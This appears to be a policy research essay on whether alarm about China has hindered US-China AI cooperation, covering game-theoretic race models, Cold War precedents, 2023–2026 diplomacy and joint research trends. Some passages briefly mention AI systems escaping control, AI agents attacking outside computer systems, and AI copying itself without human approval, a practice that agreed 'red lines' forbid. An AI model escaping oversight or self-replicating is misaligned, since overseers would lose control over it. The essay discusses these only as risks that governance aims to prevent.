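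Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, which is more than racing only when p is above 75%. Both governments could therefore prefer joint restraint and still race, if each were only 70% sure that the other would hold back.

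Verification can help by raising that confidence, and good defences can reduce how much is needed by making betrayal less harmful. If defences raised the payoff for being deserted from 0 to 2, restraint would need only 50% confidence. Jervis likewise argues that states that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they react.

This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that talks will go best when the United States is far ahead, since a country with a large lead is in less danger if it is cheated. But Jervis adds that a state which is safe because it is stronger than all others can also exploit them, so they have reason to arm. He prefers protection that cannot be used to threaten anyone. Repairing software and guarding against engineered viruses come closer to that than a large lead in AI that can attack computer networks.

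Jervis also suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking much itself, and neither gains much by cheating once.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to prevent a race, because each side would most like to race while the other holds back. If the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for racing together and 0 for being left behind, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 4 instead of 3.

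Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each country holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. With the same payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. The belief in a decisive strategic advantage is harmful partly because a government that expects one victory to settle everything has no later rounds to worry about, and so loses this reason for restraint.

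Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the competition is more like a stag hunt than a race. One of their reasons is that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it. That is true of a downloadable model, but it does not show that the two governments are in a stag hunt, which requires each side to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. An American leader who wanted military superiority above all might prefer to race alone, even if both countries could use the same chatbots.

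*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The games leave out that governments can negotiate, change their minds and misread each other, and that the people inside them often want different things. They are most useful for working out what someone must believe for restraint or racing to make sense.

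### How "Against racing to AGI" turns a race into a stag hunt

*Against racing to AGI* represents the view of people who want to race as a prisoner's dilemma, then changes the payoffs. It first lowers the payoff when both sides race, because a race would increase the risk of catastrophe. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Finally, it raises the payoff for joint restraint, because cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely.

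The first four rows below show its payoffs, and the last row shows them with one number changed. The right-hand column, which follows from the payoffs, shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice.

| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
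| Racing together is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over 33% |
| Being left behind is much worse | 5 | 3 | 1 | −5 | Over 75% |

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. The paper says that after the second step racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. Only the third step gives a government a reason to hold back. The paper justifies the higher value with the benefits of cooperation, which exist only if an agreement works. A reader who doubts that China would keep an agreement could reasonably leave the value at 3.

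The paper warns against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order. Changing the last payoff from 0 to −5 leaves the order the same, but it raises how confident each government must be that the other will hold back, from 33% to 75%. The matrix can therefore show that two governments with these preferences could both sensibly hold back, but not how much they should trust each other before they try.

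The result could also shift towards restraint. The paper mentions but sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between two countries made extinction likely enough, it could be worse for each of them than being left behind. If the other payoffs stayed as they are in the fourth row, each government should then hold back whatever its rival did.

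The paper's best reply to supporters of the race is that a government can influence what its rival does, and this reply doesn't depend on any of these exact values. With the payoffs in the fourth row, if China had a 20% chance of holding back whatever the United States did, racing would be worth 1.4 to the United States and restraint only 1. But if American restraint raised that chance to 40%, restraint would be worth 2. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because it treats such certainty as unrealistic.

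Threats could influence a rival too. The paper discusses a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which each country would be ready to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. This would make racing alone less attractive, but only if both governments believed the threat. If data centres became too secure to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which could start a war between nuclear powers. The paper reaches no conclusion on whether such a policy would do more good than harm.

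### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies forecast as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961 the agencies, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, and the real number was probably four.

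The fear of a missile gap probably damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was looking for missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed over the incident two weeks later. The leaders had planned to discuss a nuclear test ban. Without the fear of a gap, President Eisenhower would have had less reason to risk a flight so close to the summit, though he might have approved it anyway. Relations later recovered enough for the two countries to set up a hotline and agree to a partial test ban in 1963.

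Kennedy's officials knew in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said the country had more weapons than it needed because it had guarded against a possible Soviet build-up. He added that each side's preparations prompted the other's. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

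This sequence only partly fits the spiral model. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev had also used his imaginary arsenal to press demands over West Berlin, which is how an ambitious rival behaves in the deterrence model. Americans had greatly overestimated his arsenal, but they were right that he wanted to push the United States back. Similarly, critics of the alarm about China may show that its AI is weaker than people think without showing that its government is harmless.

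Khrushchev's boasts also backfired, because they encouraged the Americans to build more missiles. Ferguson sees a similar danger in news reports about AI's role in the American war with Iran in 2026. He thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway.

Some who promoted the missile gap stood to gain from it. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats when doing so served their interests. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite photographs could settle the argument about launchers, but they can't show how capable a secret model is. A mistaken belief that China is ahead, or far behind,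 could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already given them up in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

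In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

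The treaty made cheating easy. It had no inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States showed restraint, but the Soviet Union did not, even though it had signed the treaty. This is a serious warning against relying on a Chinese promise without a way to check it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker evidence for the deterrence model, in which an ambitious state sees restraint as weakness and demands more. Soviet leaders made no demands based on these weapons, because they were hiding them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he moved to the United States that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If other Soviet officials thought the same, fear helped to keep the programme going. In that case, inspections might have helped by exposing the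 Soviet laboratories and by showing Soviet officials that the Americans really had stopped.

The United States could also withstand Soviet cheating. It had given up biological weapons partly because it thought its nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, so the Soviet programme did not leave it defenceless. Luck mattered as well, since a worse accident than Sverdlovsk could have started an epidemic.

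The harm from being cheated would vary just as much between agreements on AI. If China broke a promise to warn other countries about escaped AI systems, the United States would be about as well off as it was before the promise. If China secretly kept training stronger models while American companies paused, it could take the lead before anyone noticed.

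## Whether alarm has held back talks between governments

So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to things that would do them little harm if the other side cheated. They have signed broad declarations, said that people should control nuclear weapons, and promised to warn each other about AI incidents. Critics of the alarm think the two countries would have achieved more without it. To test that, one has to check whether American alarm changed when talks advanced or stalled.

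### From Bletchley to Lima

Alarm limited China's role at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but did not keep China away. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, but he kept it. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain left China out of some sessions, and China had no part in an understanding on testing models before release.

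Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

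At the United Nations that year, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's non-binding resolution on AI. The American one was about safe AI, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build and use it.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge has no means of verification and probably did not change either country's plans. Even so, China took six months to agree after an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

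### Two plans in one week

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain gave different reasons, saying the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

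In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China published its own plan for global AI governance. The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI that year.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced an agreement to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on the subject. They signed nothing on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) sensibly suggests judging the year by whether the two countries got past a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

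The promised dialogue began in New York on 20 September. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng's delegation discussed trade and AI in the same meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

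Xi accepted the idea within days. During his state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and extended their trade truce by two months. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps were worthwhile.

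Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, but Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took the post as a sign that Trump still opposed guardrails. The White House announcement said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it AI.

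After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced the understanding on humans and military decisions. He first applied it to "any military decisions", then only to "major military actions". AsiaOne reports that the understanding includes other safeguards but does not name them.

In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua mentions AI safety and human control but not the military understanding. Both governments had published the nuclear pledge in 2024, so the omission is a reason for caution, although such summaries leave a lot out. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American description of what the two leaders said to each other.

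### Did the November session take place?

The incident channel is also mostly a promise. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

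The two governments had left such details for a session in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a post by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quotes someone involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September. The post lists what the negotiators still had to settle:

- which risks count as major, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control
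- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if a government fails to report one.

Bessent's plans partly matched this list. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

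It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, the caption to an article by Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. By 5 December, neither government had publicly reported holding or postponing it. Officials may have met privately, or they may have treated the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the session. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but until the two governments settle the details, an official who learns of an escaped AI system has no public rule on whether to warn the other side.

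### Standards and international bodies

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. American officials had planned it for allies and partners, so rivalry with China was part of the reason for China's absence.

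China also had no obvious institute to send. It presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, and that is a coalition of existing institutions. Members of the network have a security reason to be selective about who joins, because detailed results on how to get a model to attack computers could help a rival do the same. Leaving China out means the two countries have no regular official forum for agreeing how to measure dangerous abilities.

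China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation would have its headquarters in Shanghai. Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that whoever hosts such a body can influence its agenda. The United States could therefore have good reasons to stay out even without alarm about Chinese AI. But China can proceed without the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July.

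The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, China voted in favour and the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

Turbov blames the race narrative for Western neglect of this wider work. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies had similar goals and differed mainly in their methods, though the researchers had expected rival camps. To make AI decisions open to challenge, for example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) relies on officials who have the final say, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them.

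Such goals are easier to agree on than limits on a dangerous model, and most of the priorities Turbov lists concern everyday uses of AI. His findings also show that a lot of cooperation went ahead despite the race narrative. Any Western government that ignored this cooperation lost influence over rules that others went on to write.

### Signs that alarm got in the way

Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that the race narrative makes it hard for politicians to cooperate without seeming to give up an advantage. Xiao thinks it also worsens the security dilemma between the two countries.

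There is some evidence in both countries that alarm has held back talks between governments. The Chinese participant in Transformer's report said the AI Action Plan had hurt advocates of guardrails inside China. In the United States, critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists to discuss the dangers of AI, which may have discouraged other politicians from holding similar events. But neither case shows that a government cancelled talks. Sanders does not conduct American foreign policy, and President Trump discussed AI with Xi three times in 2026.

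There is better evidence of limits on what the talks can achieve. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. "Whoever wins with AI wins", he had told reporters earlier that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent can offer China warnings and testing methods under that policy, but can hardly offer limits on American AI. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

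Even this may not be purely an effect of fear, because Trump might oppose guardrails for the sake of growth alone.

### Talks and alarm at the same time

Alarm has not made talks impossible, because the two governments have met even when it was high. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that days before Trump flew to Beijing, American prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor accused of working for the Chinese government. The administration had also sanctioned Chinese companies and accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI. Something similar happened around most of the earlier and later meetings.

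| Talks | What the United States was doing |
|---|---|
| Bletchley and California, November 2023 | Had tightened chip controls the month before |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened chip controls again about two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI |
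| Washington, September 2026 | Kept chip controls in place and off the agenda |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened chip rules the same week |

American alarm was also high in 2025, when there were no formal AI talks. Since it was high in both good and bad years for talks, it cannot explain much of the difference between them. It could still have made every round less productive. We can't rule that out from the table, because there was no period of low alarm for comparison.

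### Taiwan, trade and other obstacles

Beijing has said that it broke off talks on subjects other than AI because of Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. There is no equally clear case of Beijing ending AI talks because of chip controls or hostile speeches.

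AI talks have also tended to recover along with the rest of the relationship. At the November 2023 meeting that led to the AI talks in Geneva, Biden and Xi also agreed to restore military contacts. In September 2026 the AI agreements came with others on tariffs, military communications and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. One would expect this if general diplomacy mattered more than alarm about AI.

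One exception is 2025, when American and Chinese officials met several times about trade but not formally about AI. Alarm may be the reason, though the tariff war was more urgent and the new administration was much less interested in AI risk than Biden's had been.

China has held back too. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed guidelines on military AI that included keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China did not, though Xi agreed to much the same nuclear principle with Biden two months later. Perhaps Beijing preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington, as an equal. American alarm can't have been the only obstacle, because the United States had endorsed the guidelines.

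American distrust of global governance explains the disputes at the UN better than fear of China does. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue in September but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed the rules because they would harm innovation.

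This could also become a problem for the bilateral talks. According to the Chinese state television account, the talks should give more countries a voice in AI governance, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

Doubts about compliance have mattered less so far, since neither the nuclear pledge nor the agreements of 2026 include any known means of verification. Such doubts would matter far more for an agreement to slow AI development, but there is no public sign that either government has proposed one.

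### Why talks grew in 2026

Critics have to explain why talks expanded in 2026 while the United States was tightening controls and accusing China of theft. The expansion is also a problem for people who want a large American lead before serious talks, because Beijing agreed to an incident channel when that lead was only a matter of months. Fear of AI, bargaining strength and trade diplomacy could each help explain it.

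Fear of AI fits the timing and subject of the talks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had worried officials in both countries before the May summit. By September AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, and a channel for warnings about AI incidents is a natural response. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the talks would cover the risks of increasingly powerful models. But Trump seems less worried than his officials. He called off the testing order six days after leaving Beijing, which he probably would not have done if he were very afraid of AI.

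According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after the partnerships announced in July. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. The commentators also have an obvious interest in portraying the United States as anxious.

A weaker version of their argument, that some of the alarm led to talks instead of preventing them, is more plausible. Asia Times expected the September talks to cover intellectual property protection as well as the risks of frontier models. Americans who believe that Chinese companies are copying their models, and that hackers are using Chinese ones, have a reason to raise both with Beijing.

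Trade diplomacy best explains when and how the two governments met. They held the AI dialogue inside their trade talks, under the officials who handle tariffs. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that Xi's language in May was meant to extend the trade truce, and that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue was an easy way to help keep relations calm, whether or not Chinese leaders were worried about AI.

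Trade diplomacy does not explain why the two governments chose to discuss AI incidents when they could have filled the agenda with soybeans and rare earths. The trade truce probably gave officials regular meetings, and the AI advances of 2026 gave them a new subject to discuss. American alarm did not stop the talks, partly because both governments were willing to leave chips out of them. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the third meeting.

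If this is right, a tariff dispute threatens the AI dialogue more than another speech about winning the AI race would. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to decide what happens to the truce. If the truce collapsed and the AI talks continued, that would be the best evidence yet that both governments fear the technology enough to discuss it regardless of their trade relations.

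## Whether alarm has reduced joint research

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). But their ties have weakened since about 2019, at least relative to the size of the field. One cause is American suspicion of China, and another is that China now has so many researchers that they need foreign partners less.

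### Counting joint papers

Counts differ on when the number of joint AI papers stopped growing. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, reported Stanford figures showing a fall from more than 10,000 in 2020 to about 9,660 in 2021. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found a rise of about 3% between the same two years. Stanford's next report, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), also showed a small rise of 2.1%, the slowest growth since 2010. Together, these figures suggest that growth had almost stopped by 2021.

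Later evidence suggests that joint research has declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 in their data. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that collaboration across 74 technologies also peaked in 2019. In those fields, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, and just over a quarter do now.

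Researchers in the US and China still work together. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 141 joint papers among the 5,290 (about 3%) at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Joint papers' share of each country's output can mislead because China's total output has grown so fast. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them joint. If China's output rises to 4,000 and nothing else changes, joint papers fall from 10% to 2.5% of Chinese papers but stay at 10% of American ones. Something similar happened in AI. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers papers up to 2021, found that American researchers were increasingly likely to work with Chinese ones, while China's rate of working with Americans had slipped since 2017.

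Across the sciences, too, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell while their number rose. The share peaked in 2018 at 26.6%, or about 110,000 papers, according to Scientific American. By 2023 it had dropped by about seven points, but China's output had almost doubled, so the number had risen to roughly 147,000. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) warns against treating the falling share as proof that policy reduced collaboration.

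China's growth cannot explain the whole decline, though. ASPI found that the volume of US-China research had also fallen since 2019, and Scientific American reports that the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell more than the share with co-authors from any other country. If Chinese scientists had just needed foreigners less, the decline would probably have been more even across countries.

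Co-authorship data also leave out conversations, visits, shared code and most work inside companies, and a paper may appear years after its authors stopped talking. A Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as an American author, so the data miss one of the main ways Chinese researchers contribute to American AI.

### What the China Initiative did

In August 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, about 90% of whom had Chinese funding or activities. The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in November 2018 and ended it in 2022.

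The best studies of these investigations compare exposed scientists with similar unexposed ones, before and after 2018. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the investigations caused any new gap between them.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used this method on American life scientists. They compared 35,140 scientists who had co-written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic, so travel restrictions are unlikely to explain all of it. In interviews, scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

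The work of researchers in China suffered too. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) compared those who had worked closely with Americans with those who had worked closely with Europeans. Relative to the European-linked group, the American-linked group's citations fell by 13% and its publications in top journals by about 12%. The American-linked researchers did not find equally good co-authors elsewhere.

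*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics more broadly, using publications and more than 800,000 online CVs. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive. Output fell little or not at all among researchers in China who had relied on American science. This seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues, but Flynn and colleagues were studying people who used American research, and losing a co-author is probably worse than losing touch with published work that anyone can read.

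Flynn and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of alarm itself. Many of the changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative. They also affected ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China, and student enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting to hostility as well as to rules. They inferred ethnicity from names, which is imprecise, but such errors would usually make an effect look smaller.

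This was hostility towards China in general, however. Most American policymakers began to worry about a race to AGI only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That fear may have prolonged the decline, but it cannot have started it, because the decline began years earlier. None of the three studies isolates AI, and the one with the clearest comparison is about biomedicine, where scientists depend heavily on federal grants and so have more to fear from the NIH than AI researchers at companies do.

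### What scientists say, and what they do

Surveys give larger numbers but weaker evidence. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

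Xie and colleagues' sample was not random, and they warn that it probably exaggerates the harm. They ran the survey for an organisation that Chinese-American scholars founded in response to the arrest of Gang Chen, an MIT engineer against whom prosecutors later dropped all charges. Frightened people were more likely to hear about the survey and reply. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey that is more useful because its questions were about behaviour. Of the scientists at top American universities who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly.

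Many more people think about leaving than leave. The Carnegie Endowment traced researchers who presented papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers then working in the United States, 87 were still doing research there in 2025, according to Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*. That is reassuring about people who had already settled, but it doesn't cover students who never came. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

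### Barriers in both countries

American visa policy has been erratic. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would revoke the visas of many more Chinese students, but by August President Trump had said that 600,000 would be welcome. The $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas, introduced that September, applies to every nationality, so alarm about China does not explain it.

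Governments have also cut funding and official support for joint research. The Biden administration narrowed the US-China science agreement, and members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative, according to ASPI. Some allies went further. Britain's main research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Australia's equivalent cut its funding for projects with partners in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies.

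American AI companies have also imposed limits. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025. These limits make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to study the most capable models. They can also put off staff. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, said one of his main reasons was Anthropic's description of China as an adversary.

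Fear of losing secrets limits contact on the Chinese side too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets.

In March 2026, a mistake in the NeurIPS handbook quickly led to a damaging dispute. The handbook linked to a broad American sanctions database, which seemed to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The organisers withdrew the rule four days later. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. A narrower rule still bars it from accepting papers from anyone on the US Treasury's list of blocked persons.

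By then the China Association for Science and Technology had stopped funding scholars to attend the conference and stopped counting papers published there as achievements (*Statement*, 2026). It kept both measures after the apology. One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that he was unsure whether to submit a paper. Another scientist said many of his peers had decided not to, because they feared that submitting would look politically incorrect at home and harm their careers. The American rule was in place for less than a week, and most of the lasting harm came from the Chinese response. But that response was so strong partly because Chinese scientists already expected to be shut out.

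### Were the restrictions aimed at real threats?

Some of the threats are real. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party identified more than 2,000 papers that were partly funded by the Pentagon and had co-authors from China's defence research institutions. Those papers were public, but collaborators also share practical knowledge that is never published.

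The China Initiative was poorly aimed at such cases. Aghion and colleagues note that only a small share of its prosecutions included charges of economic espionage. Many were against academics who had not declared Chinese jobs or income when they applied for federal grants. A government has good reason to want that information, since hidden payments can give a foreign state influence over a scientist. But universities can usually deal with a failure to declare without a criminal trial. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) saw very little, if any, evidence that the programme had found trade secrets passed to China. He was editor of the *Science* journals and was speaking for a community that the programme had angered.

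The Ding case also suggests that the government did not need a special programme to prosecute such cases. Prosecutors charged him under ordinary laws two years after the China Initiative ended. Limits on joint papers would not have stopped an employee from copying files. The 2020 visa proclamation is better targeted because it depends on links to particular institutions, though it can still exclude a harmless student because of the university they attended.

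ASPI views the restrictions more favourably and thinks the fall in collaboration shows that they are having an effect. Collaboration has fallen, but that does not show that the lost projects were the dangerous ones. Flynn and colleagues also found changes among scientists with no ties to China, which suggests that many people changed their behaviour for no security benefit.

### What survived

Expert dialogue on AI risk grew during the same years. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes several track-two dialogues, or talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. The longest-running, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began in 2019 and has held 12 rounds. It has produced a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which the two institutions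 updated in January 2026.

Leading scientists from China and the West have met five times since October 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China and the United States.

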